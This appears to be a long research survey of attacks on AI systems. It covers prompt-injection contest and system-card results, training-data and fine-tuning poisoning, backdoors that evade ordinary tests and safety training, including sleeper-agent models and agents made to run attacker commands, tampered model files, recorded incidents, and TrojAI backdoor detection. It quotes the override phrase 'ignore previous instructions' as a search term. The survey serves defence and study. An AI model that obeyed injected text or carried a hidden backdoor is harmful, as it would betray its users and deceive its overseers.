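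More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between a model's score on a hard science test and its failure rate was weak and not statistically significant, and the developer's training methods seemed to matter more. One attack text, with small changes in wording, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded on Opus 4.5. As with altered pictures, an attacker can prepare an injection on one model and use it on another, but preparing it on a strong model helps.

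The contest was easier than a real attack in that participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But they had only one turn, which made it harder because they could not build up an attack over several messages.

The organisers have repeated the contest with new scenarios and models, because fixed tests go out of date quickly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the developer Reflection, lists five more rounds between early 2026 and August. It also describes a three-week public bounty for attacks on agents as companies deploy them, which should give a better picture of whole systems than tests of models with simulated tools.

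### Results for recent models

Developers now publish injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Claude's system cards show a large improvement during 2026. In February, a single injection attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, according to VentureBeat. Given up to 200 attempts, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with extra safeguards on. The same model withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment.

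The Decoder reports that by July, attacks on Claude Opus 5 had failed in all 129 scenarios of a web-browsing test. On a general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 lists injection resistance as the model's largest gain in agent safety. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on an external injection test.

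OpenAI's August update for GPT-5.6 gives separate results for direct and indirect injection. According to TechRepublic, the Sol version failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks written by an automated attacker, while average success rates for indirect attacks were between 2.94% and 3.77% across the three versions. OpenAI has done far better at stopping users from overriding its instructions than at stopping attacks hidden in the documents users open.

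Most evidence on Gemini comes from outside Google. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from their contest, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. The security company PromptArmor says *FrontierBreach*, its test of agents doing office work, is the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses that others miss, but even one working attack shows that a model is not immune.

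Zero failures in a test do not prove immunity. Even if the 129 browsing scenarios were a random sample of real situations, a system that fails in 2.3% of those situations would still pass all 129 about one time in 20. Attackers also look for situations that the testers left out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has also acknowledged that developers may never fully solve prompt injection.

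### Why the rates differ, and what a low one means

These figures measure different things, so they are a poor basis for ranking the models. Claude Opus 4.5 has three failure rates in the work of Dziemian and colleagues alone: 0.5% of all attempts in the contest, 2.5% of the attacks that had already worked on some model, and 35% of scenarios (13 of 37) in which it failed at least once. Tests by different organisations also differ in who attacks, what the attacker knows, how many tries count as one attack, which safeguards are on, and whether the attack has to stay hidden. For example, the 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 allows 15 attempts, while OpenAI's 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol is an average over attack attempts in its own test environments. Neither figure is the probability that an attacker will break into a real product.

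A low success rate per attempt gives limited protection if the attacker can keep trying, as with the 392 tries in the jailbreaking comparison. If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 39% after 100 attempts (1 − 0.995^100) and 92% after 500. Emails cost almost nothing to send, so an attacker could easily make 500 attempts.

Real attempts are not independent, however. In the contest, Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts over 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 per scenario. If each attempt had had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the model would have failed at least once in about 30 scenarios, but it failed in only 13. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 show the same pattern. With an independent 17.8% chance per attempt, an attack would be almost certain to succeed within 40 tries, yet about a fifth of attacks still failed after 200.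 Some situations are much easier to exploit than the average suggests, and others may resist every attempt.

Someone running an agent therefore learns less from the average rate than from knowing which tasks fail and what the agent can do when they fail. An attacker who finds a weak task can also use it against many people at once. If an injected email works one time in 200, sending it to 10,000 users of the assistant would compromise about 50 of them.

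## How can a model or its data be corrupted?

Some attacks change the model itself or the data behind its answers, unlike adversarial examples and injected text, which leave the model unchanged. These changes affect everyone who later uses the system. Attackers can make them as soon as developers start collecting training data and can continue after release, when the model receives updates and looks up documents.

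### Lower accuracy or a hidden backdoor

Vassilev and colleagues classify poisoning by its effect. Availability poisoning makes a model worse across its whole task. In 2008, Nelson and colleagues poisoned a spam filter with spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate email. The filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam and blocked more legitimate messages. An attacker could poison the drone's recogniser in a similar way by labelling many trucks as buses. The attacker may need to corrupt a large share of the training set, because the model still learns from the correctly labelled trucks. The developer will usually notice the drop in accuracy.

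For language models, a common measure of quality is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) defines the damage at a poison rate ε, the share of the training text that is corrupted, as

Δ(ε) = P_poisoned(ε) / P_clean − 1

P_poisoned and P_clean are the perplexities of a poisoned model and a matching clean one, measured on clean text. A Δ of 0.05 means the poisoned model's perplexity is 5% higher. The damage depends on the poison rate ε, the model's size and how far training has progressed, so a poison rate that barely harms one model may harm another more.

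Targeted poisoning changes a model's answer for a few chosen inputs, such as pictures of one particular truck, while backdoor poisoning changes it for any input that contains the trigger. Both barely affect overall accuracy, so measuring it doesn't alert the developer. Checking the labels may not help either, because in a clean-label attack the attacker alters only the examples and every label is correct. Makers of malware detectors are exposed to clean-label attacks when they collect files from the public, because an attacker can submit files and doesn't need to control the labels, which antivirus software assigns.

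### Why a backdoored model passes ordinary tests

Suppose a supplier trains two recognisers for the drone, one on clean pictures and the other on the same pictures plus some pictures of trucks with a small mark on them, which are labelled "bus". The customer tests both on 1,000 ordinary pictures, and only the attacker knows to test them on marked trucks.

| Test pictures | Clean model | Backdoored model |
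|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ordinary pictures | 950 correct (95.0%) | 948 correct (94.8%) |
| 100 marked trucks | 94 correct (94%) | 3 correct (3%) |

The customer sees only the first row, where the difference is smaller than chance alone often produces in a test of this size.

The backdoor lowers accuracy so little because the poisoned pictures don't conflict with the clean ones. Training reduces the total error over all the pictures, and the mark lets the model learn both that plain trucks are trucks and that marked trucks are buses. If the attacker had mislabelled trucks at random, no rule could have fitted all the labels, and accuracy on ordinary trucks would have fallen.

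An ordinary test is also unlikely to contain the trigger. If something like the mark appears in one picture in 100,000, a test of 1,000 pictures has about a 1% chance of including it (1 − 0.99999^1000). Even if it did, the customer would see only one more error among about fifty.

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran a programme on backdoors called TrojAI. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes backdoors that are harder still to find by chance. Some respond to the trigger only on one kind of object, so a tester who tried the right mark on the wrong vehicle would get a normal answer. A backdoor in an object detector can make it miss one marked object while still finding all the others in the picture.

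### The 250-document study

Developers first train a large language model on a huge collection of text, much of it from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. An attacker can poison this collection by publishing text that the developer later collects, without access to the developer's computers. Researchers had generally assumed that the attacker must control a fixed percentage of the collection, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

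Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They usually used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

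The planted behaviour was mild. The model was meant to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it without further training. They gave each model 300 pieces of ordinary text, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

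The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at all four model sizes, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. At 0.1%, a rate used in earlier work, the attacker would have needed about 260 million poisoned tokens for the same model. One possible reason larger models did not need more poisoned documents is that they learn more from each example, which offsets the extra clean text.

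A second experiment tested a different behaviour, switching from English to German, in a public model with 6.9 billion parameters. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, and the rate depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples.

The study does not show that 250 web pages can compromise a commercial assistant, because Souly and colleagues placed the documents in the training set themselves and did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic adds that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and that earlier work had found it harder to plant backdoors that produce vulnerable code or bypass safeguards. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is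 getting text into the training set, rather than writing enough of it.

### Getting into the data and surviving later training

Two studies from 2026 address these gaps. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment planted on someone else's web page would reach a training set. They used saved copies of pages and posted nothing on real sites. About 3.4% of the pages had comments, text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted ones, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for language and quality. At these rates, about 0.13% of pages would carry a planted comment into the training set. To get 250 documents through, an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. The estimate uses only one public set of filters, and some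 sites may block automated comments in ways that a saved page does not show.

Graf and colleagues also trained models on text that favoured one company over a competitor. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, chose the favoured company 19.0 percentage points more often than a clean model did. The difference fell to 2.6 points after further training on clean examples of how to follow instructions. The smallest model kept more of the bias, with the difference falling from 18.6 points to 7.4.

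Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend with a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models to work as agents that operate a computer through typed commands, and planted a backdoor that made the agents run a command chosen by the attacker. They poisoned only the pretraining text, again at 0.1%, and kept the three later stages of training clean. They gave each agent 32 tries at every test request and counted an attack as successful if at least one produced the command. The attack succeeded on 13.1% of requests for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% for 1.7 billion and 92.7% for 4 billion.

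Those rates are for a trigger that could already appear in a user's request. With a trigger that the attacker had to insert, the largest model's rate was 10.5%. Success also depended heavily on the style of the poisoned documents, and a different style cut the 92.7% rate to 3.2%. Larger models are therefore not consistently easier or harder to poison. The two studies may also disagree because Graf and colleagues planted a bias that was always active, whereas clean training is unlikely to remove a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the training data.

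The test closest to the 250-document study used 2,500 short documents, about 500,000 tokens in total. It used the weaker trigger, which the attacker has to insert. After all the later training, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command on 1.4% of requests, a figure from a single training run. A similar amount of poisoned text reliably produced gibberish in the earlier study, but here it rarely produced a harmful action in a finished agent.

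The developer would have seen little sign of the poisoning. On standard tests after pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. On requests without the trigger, the poisoned agents produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of tries.

### Borrowed models and fine-tuning

Many organisations start from a pretrained model that someone else has published, because training their own would cost too much. An attacker can publish a backdoored model or break into a trusted supplier. Organisations receive the weights and some test scores, but usually cannot inspect the training data.

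Adapting the model to a new task may not remove the backdoor. In 2017, Gu and colleagues demonstrated this with image classifiers in *BadNets*, the first work on backdoors of this kind. A later attack, BadEncoder, targeted a model that converts images into numbers that other models use, so one backdoor could affect several products. An attacker can also hide a backdoor in a model's structure rather than its weights. Reese and colleagues consider this kind easier to catch, because a buyer can compare the structure with the published design.

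Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. To poison it, an attacker must get examples or ratings into that set, perhaps as a contractor or an employee. The smaller set is easier to check, but a few bad examples can still be enough. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the backdoor worked, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Without the trigger, the models still refused, so a normal safety test would have missed the backdoor.

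Some developers also train models on people's judgements of which answer is better. Reese and colleagues describe one attack on this process that needed about 5% of the judgements to be wrong, and another, on a different training method, that needed 0.5%.

Safety training does not reliably remove a backdoor from a model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into language models and then applied standard safety training, which failed to remove them. Training on adversarial prompts sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the unsafe behaviour better hidden.

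### Packaging, download and hosting

A finished model is a set of files, so anyone who can replace the files can replace the model. On a public download site, an attacker may need only an account to upload a backdoored copy of a popular model under a name that differs by a letter or two, as researchers demonstrated with PoisonGPT. A user who downloads the copy by mistake gets a model that works as expected on ordinary requests. Some model files can also carry malicious code that attacks the user's computer rather than changing the model's answers.

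An attacker might also break into the service that hosts a model. Researchers at the security company Wiz found weaknesses in AI services run by SAP and Hugging Face that gave them access to other customers' private models or data. According to Reese and colleagues, such weaknesses could let an intruder alter the models. Customers would then download a tampered file even from the correct address. A digital signature can expose a file that someone changed after the publisher signed it, but not a backdoor that was already there.

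### Updates and retraining on field data

Models also change after release. In federated learning, many devices train their own copies of a model and send the changes to a central server, which combines them into a new shared version. A hospital or phone can contribute without handing over its data. An attacker who controls some of the devices can send harmful changes, and the server's operator cannot inspect the data behind them.

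Vassilev and colleagues report that an attacker usually has to control a large percentage of the devices to lower the shared model's accuracy. A backdoor leaves accuracy intact, but most such backdoors fade unless the compromised devices keep taking part in training. Servers can discard changes that look unusual, but a determined attacker can make harmful changes resemble normal ones.

Retraining on field data can let attackers corrupt a model they can't access. Factories and power plants use detectors that learn normal sensor readings and raise an alarm when readings deviate from them. Because equipment ages and conditions shift, operators often retrain these detectors on recent readings. An attacker who can influence the readings during that period can teach the detector to treat signs of a later attack as normal. The update looks routine to the operator, but the detector then raises fewer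 alarms than it should. Vassilev and colleagues trace the few documented cases of real-world poisoning to systems that kept learning after release.

The drone's recogniser is vulnerable in the same way when its developers retrain it on footage from earlier flights, although the people who label the footage may catch some of the errors.

### Changes to stored weights

An attacker who can write to the weights can corrupt a model without poisoning its training data. Reese and colleagues describe BadEdit, a method that changes selected weights directly using only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts. In two older language models, with 1.5 billion and 6 billion parameters, the attack success rate was often close to 100%, and performance on clean inputs hardly fell. Grimes and colleagues went further and made a model respond to a whole topic, such as computer science, instead of a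 fixed phrase, so a search for suspicious words could miss the trigger.

Both methods require access to the weights, which an employee, an intruder or someone who redistributes a public model might have. The altered file has the same size and structure as the original, and the model passes the same tests. An operator with a trusted copy can detect the change by comparing the files, but someone who received only the altered version has nothing to compare it with.

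A running model uses a copy of its weights in the computer's memory, where each weight is a string of bits. A fault that flips one bit can change a weight enormously, for example from 0.5 to 32,768 in a common 16-bit format. Some flips have no visible effect and others wreck the model's output, so an attacker who wants to plant a precise behaviour must control which bits change.

Attackers can cause such faults deliberately with Rowhammer, a technique that disturbs memory cells by repeatedly accessing their neighbours. The attacker generally has to run a program on the same machine. Vassilev and colleagues mention Rowhammer as a way to steal a model, but flipping bits in the weights would also alter it. The operator might see strange answers even though the model's file on disk is intact, so checking the file would find nothing. Reloading the file would restore the correct weights until the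 next fault. Error-correcting memory automatically repairs many single-bit flips.

### Documents a deployed model looks up

Many assistants search a collection of documents before they answer, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. A company might connect an assistant to its internal handbook so that the assistant can answer questions about current policy without retraining. Anyone who can edit the handbook can change the assistant's answers. They may add instructions, as in prompt injection, or false information, such as the wrong bank details for a supplier.

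Some agents also keep a memory of past tasks and consult it later. Reese and colleagues describe two attacks on this memory. AgentPoison plants misleading examples in it, and MINJA adds harmful records through ordinary conversation with the agent. A MINJA attacker needs no direct access to the memory, so limiting who can edit it would not stop the attack.

Tests of the model alone will not reveal poisoned documents, because its weights have not changed. However, the operator can read the documents and use a log of searches to find which ones led to a wrong answer. Deleting a poisoned document stops further searches from finding it, but false information the agent has already copied into its memory will remain.

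## Which of these attacks have been recorded outside research?

Criminals, propagandists and website owners have tried to tamper with civilian AI systems. They have passed identity checks with wigs and prepared video, hidden malicious code in AI software, and planted instructions for AI models on web pages. Most of these methods are much simpler than those in the research literature. Public records contain little evidence that attackers have computed adversarial examples, but the records are too incomplete to rule it out.

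### What the public records contain

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI, kept by MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. According to CTID (2024), a MITRE research centre, the catalogue's case studies come from real attacks or from realistic exercises by red teams, people authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examined these cases and other supposedly real-world attacks. It found that academics had carried out some of them without malice, and that it was unclear who would want to carry out similar attacks maliciously.

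Since September 2025, ATLAS has also rated the evidence for each technique. A "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and a "realized" one has appeared in a real incident (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). Only a "realized" rating is evidence that actual attackers have used a technique, and it does not show how often.

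The MITRE ATLAS catalogue held 33 case studies in September 2025 and 57 in 2026, according to the training company EC-Council. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a joint project with companies that added more than 20 case studies and made it easier to submit new ones, so the increase does not necessarily mean that attacks became more common.

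The AI Incident Database is broader, covering harms and near-harms from all kinds of AI, and reviewers check each submission. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson et al., 2022) describes a search of its more than 1,600 reports in August 2022. The term "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. The search may have missed other attacks, because a journalist writing about a fraud is unlikely to use either term.

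Most incident databases rely on media articles rather than reports from victims, as Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) note in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*. A victim may never notice an attack, since a misread picture or a wrong answer looks like an ordinary model error. A company that does notice may keep quiet to protect its reputation. If the attacker got in with a stolen password, the company may log the event as ordinary hacking and never check whether anyone changed the model.

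Other practices make attacks look more common than they are. webpro255's *Awesome AI Agent Attacks* has a timeline of "real" incidents, but one of its April 2026 entries is the disclosure of a software flaw rather than an attack. Security companies' threat reports are based on what the companies see on customers' networks, which is better evidence than a news story, but many of these companies sell protection against the threats they describe. The public record can therefore establish that a type of attack has happened, but it is poor evidence of how often.

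### Face and identity checks

Between October 2020 and December 2021, one man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California and received at least $3.4 million. The state used ID.me, a service that compares a selfie with the photo on an identity document. The man had fake driving licences with other people's details and photos of himself in wigs. The face comparison was correct, because both pictures showed the same man, but the system still accepted a false identity. ID.me's own investigators reported the fraud.

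Starting in 2018, two people in China got past the face check of a Shanghai tax system by feeding it prepared video instead of live camera footage. They issued false invoices worth about $77 million, and the case became public when prosecutors charged them. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* lists the theft as an evasion case, although the fraudsters did not need an optimised pattern like those on the printed eyeglass frames.

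In December 2024, the security company Group-IB reported detecting more than 1,100 attempts to pass an Indonesian lender's identity check with AI-altered images. That figure does not measure how many loans the fraudsters obtained.

### Model files and software packages

In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported that two models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, contained malicious code. The code would have given an attacker remote access to the computer of anyone who loaded the models. Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged the files, and the site removed them within a day of the company's warning. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a trial run than an active campaign, and no victims are known.

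Attacks on software packages have done more damage. In 2026 *Incidents Index*, an online list of AI security incidents, recorded several within a few months:

- **17 February:** An attacker published an unauthorised version of Cline, an AI coding assistant, which installed a second AI agent on users' computers. Users downloaded it about 4,000 times in eight hours. A researcher had recently shown that text injected into a bug report could compromise the way Cline published new versions.
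- **24 March:** Attackers compromised LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to many different language models, and used it to steal passwords and access keys.

On 30 April, attackers added credential-stealing code to two versions of PyTorch Lightning, a model-training tool downloaded millions of times a month. Defenders detected and contained the attack in 42 minutes.

The attackers in the LiteLLM and PyTorch Lightning cases were trying to steal login details, and there is no public evidence that they changed how any model behaved. Stolen access keys could still let an intruder reach training data or weights later. The public record contains many attacks on the software around AI and hardly any confirmed backdoors in models. This is weak evidence that backdoors are rare, because the owner of a backdoored model may never find out.

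### Instructions hidden in web pages

Researchers can search the public web for injected text without waiting for victims to report it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections. After excluding tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, it confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages in the archive, or about one page in 124,000. Two other search services brought the total to 15,387.

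The table gives the apparent purposes of these injections. Some had more than one, so the counts add up to more than the number of injections.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it write nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyrighted content | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
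| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

In the archive, site operators had placed about 80% of the injections on their own sites. Many wanted to keep AI programs from copying their pages, so they were defending their content rather than attacking a user. Job applicants had also planted text to make AI screening tools favour them, but Khodayari and colleagues found only 48 such cases.

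The researchers tested the injections by asking 13 models to summarise pages that contained them, in 5,200 trials. Smaller models that received the page as plain text complied in up to 8% of trials. Compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure, which helps a model distinguish a hidden comment from the main text.

Google searched monthly archives of two to three billion pages and also found mostly pranks, attempts to promote businesses and requests for AI programs to stay away. The few attempts at data theft were crude, but malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the underlying counts, so the increase could come from a small number of pages.

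Both searches start from well-known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", so they are more likely to find crude attacks and would miss injections worded like ordinary office messages. Neither could cover private email, and Google's archive left out most social media.

*Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes more serious cases of injection in live web pages. According to VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*, the attackers' goals included destroying data and making unauthorised payments. One page contained 24 injection attempts. Unit 42 also reported the first case it had observed of someone using injected text to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer.

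### Propaganda aimed at chatbots

In February 2024, the French government agency Viginum exposed a network of websites, now known as the Pravda network, that republishes pro-Russian material in many languages. The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024 but attracted few human readers, which led some researchers to suspect that its articles were meant for AI models. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked ten chatbots about false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers.

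A later study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* found a much smaller effect. Four chatbots repeated false claims in 5% of answers and cited the network in 8%, mostly on subjects that reliable sources had barely covered. Neither study shows that the propaganda changed a model's weights, because chatbots can also find these sites when they search the web. The network has clearly reached some chatbot users, but it is unknown whether it has poisoned any model's training data.

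### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Searching for an adversarial example usually involves calculating gradients, which measure how each small change to an input would affect the model's error. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers rarely use them, because easier methods work. They also found that, of 88 papers on attacks and defences at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 63% used images and only 20% experimented on real systems.

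The main evidence in "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" comes from a security company's detector for phishing pages, which imitate well-known websites to steal passwords. The detector compares the look of a page with the real site and sends uncertain cases to human analysts. In July 2022, it examined hundreds of thousands of pages imitating the 40 most targeted sites and could not confidently classify 9,174 of them. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of those until they had found 100 that might be deliberate attempts at evasion. Most of the others were unlike the detector's training data, for example because a company had changed its logo.

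The 100 pages used basic tricks, often several at once. Their makers changed the style of the company's name in 25 cases, blurred the logo in 23 and cropped it in 20. Some left out the logo or the name. These tricks require no knowledge of the model, and phishers have used similar ones against text-recognition software for decades.

Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove how an attacker made a particular page. Their sample also includes only pages that left the detector uncertain, so a page that fooled the detector completely would have passed as safe and never reached the analysts. The study is good evidence that simple tricks are common and sometimes work, but it could have missed the most successful attacks, including any made with gradients.

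A phishing page has to fool a person as well as a detector. In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) showed 126 participants phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector, without telling them that the study was about phishing. Some pages fooled most participants, even IT experts, while others were easy to spot. An attacker has little reason to perfect a page's evasion of the detector if its human target can then see that something is wrong.

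Real systems also have defences outside the model. On Facebook, a spammer has to get past checks for automated activity, fake accounts and unusual behaviour before a classifier of the kind researchers usually attack examines the content. Blocked spammers typically cannot tell which check caught them, so it is hard for them to improve an attack by trial and error.

Later work is mostly consistent with this. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), from Microsoft's red team, reports that simple methods fool many vision models. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) states that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a network-intrusion detector, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it adds no independent evidence.

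### Could cheap AI assistance change this?

If attackers avoid sophisticated methods because of the effort involved, they may adopt them when less effort is needed. A 2021 contest that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed shows that much of the effort lies in expertise and time. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but evaded seven detectors. Four teams succeeded on every page. The winning team of two sent the detectors only 320 queries, but they took until the last day of the six-week contest and relied on extensive knowledge of how web pages work. Another team sent 9,982 queries, probably with a program that needed little human effort. AI assistance could reduce the expertise and time that such attacks require.

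Google expects injection attacks to grow because attackers are automating their work with AI agents, and because the AI systems they target can now do more, which makes them more valuable to control. The same reasoning applies to any target valuable enough to justify months of preparation, including military systems.

There is some direct evidence that AI can do the specialist work. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) summarises a 2025 test by Carlini and colleagues of whether AI agents could break defences against adversarial examples. The best agent succeeded on 75% of simplified exercises but only 13% of defences in real research code, while a stronger language model succeeded on 54% and 21% respectively. Current models are much more capable, so these figures probably understate what an attacker could now automate.

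Evidence from actual attackers is less direct. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), of Anthropic, analysed 832 accounts that had used the company's models for malicious cyber activity. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from about 34% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. The study is about people who used AI to carry out cyberattacks, not people who attacked AI models, and it covers only accounts that Anthropic identified.

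Prospective field studies, which would follow systems in use and record attacks as they happen, could show whether attackers' methods are changing. Talluri found none in an audit of robustness research, but the audit covered only nine sources, all chosen because they deal with how to evaluate robustness. It is therefore weak evidence about whether field studies exist elsewhere.

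## Can a hidden backdoor be found in a finished model?

Owners have no reliable way to find backdoors, so the scarcity of confirmed cases in public records is not reassuring. Ordinary tests rarely reveal a backdoor. Detectors that examine the finished model can find many of them, but they work best on small models and on kinds of backdoor that the detectors' designers have seen before.

### How TrojAI tested detectors

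Much of the evidence comes from TrojAI, an IARPA programme on backdoors that began in 2020. IARPA assumed that an organisation has received a finished model from an outside supplier and must decide whether to trust it. The programme ran a series of contests, called rounds, each on a particular task. For each round, the organisers trained a set of models and planted backdoors in about half of them. Contestants received some of the models, labelled to show which had backdoors, and used them to build detectors.

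NIST kept the rest of the models hidden. Contestants submitted their detectors as software packages. NIST ran these offline on the hidden models and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. Because contestants could submit about twice a day, they might gradually tune a detector to the hidden models. To check for this, NIST held back another set of models in most rounds.

Reese and colleagues report that the organisers built 19,264 models for tasks such as recognising images, analysing text, spotting malware and navigating simulated worlds. The largest had 9 billion parameters. Each detector gave every model a probability of having a backdoor, so the leaderboard's ROC-AUC scores measure how well a detector separated backdoored models from clean ones.

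The official results cover only backdoors that worked reliably in accurate models. The organisers excluded inaccurate models because a detector might mistake ordinary errors for a backdoor. About half the models in their collections had backdoors. A real buyer would encounter a much smaller proportion, so a much larger share of the alarms would be false.

### Reading the weights

Weight analysis examines a model's weights without running it. A team starts with many models, some known to be clean and others known to be backdoored. It summarises each layer of each model in a few numbers, such as the largest weight, the average and the spread, and trains an ordinary classifier on them to tell the two groups apart. It then runs the classifier on the same numbers from the suspect model. Once the classifier is trained, checking another model is fast.

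Suppose a trigger makes the drone's recogniser label any vehicle "bus". In the final layer, each class has its own row of weights, which adds up the evidence for that class. The "bus" row has to respond both to real buses and to trucks and cars that carry the trigger, so it tends to have unusually large positive weights. A standard outlier test can pick out that row.

Comparing individual weights is harder. A network's internal units have no natural order, so two models can do the same calculation with their units in different orders, and weights in the same position then have different roles. To deal with this, one team sorted the weights by size before comparing them. On small digit-recognition models trained from different random weights, sorting raised ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. It was less useful for models adapted from public ones, whose units were probably still in the same order.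 In one such group, it lowered ROC-AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 because sorting discards information about position.

Weight analysis works less well as models grow. A small model needs fairly large changes to some of its weights to hold a backdoor, but a larger model can spread the same effect over many tiny changes that disappear among the normal variation. Larger models also yield more measurements, so the classifier needs more example models to learn from, and each example costs more to train. Contestants had about 1,000 training models in several of the early image rounds and only 12 in a language-model round in April 2024.

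Even a correct alarm is of limited use because it gives only a probability. The buyer does not learn what the trigger is or what the backdoor does, and has little proof to show the supplier.

### Working backwards to the trigger

Trigger inversion runs the model and searches for an input change that forces one outcome. The search resembles an evasion attack, but it looks for a single change δ that works on many clean pictures x at once. For each possible target class t, the defender solves

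minimise, over δ, the average of L(f(x + δ), t) + λ‖δ‖

The first term is small when the model classifies all the altered pictures as t, the second penalises large changes, and λ sets the balance between them. In a clean model, getting every truck, car and bicycle classified as a "bus" should take a large change. In a model with a backdoor to "bus", a small change is enough, because the model learned that shortcut in training. A class that needs a much smaller change than the others is therefore suspicious. Neural Cleanse introduced this comparison for image classifiers in 2019.

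The defender has to repeat the search for every class, and sometimes for every pair of classes. K-Arm, a method from the programme, concentrates on the classes where the change is shrinking fastest, which cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with searching them all. Object detectors were harder to scan because one picture can contain many boxes. Several existing scanners needed an average of 50 hours per model, but the contest allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN, which drops unpromising boxes early, finished in a few hundred seconds.

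The table gives the highest ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each method in four rounds.

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

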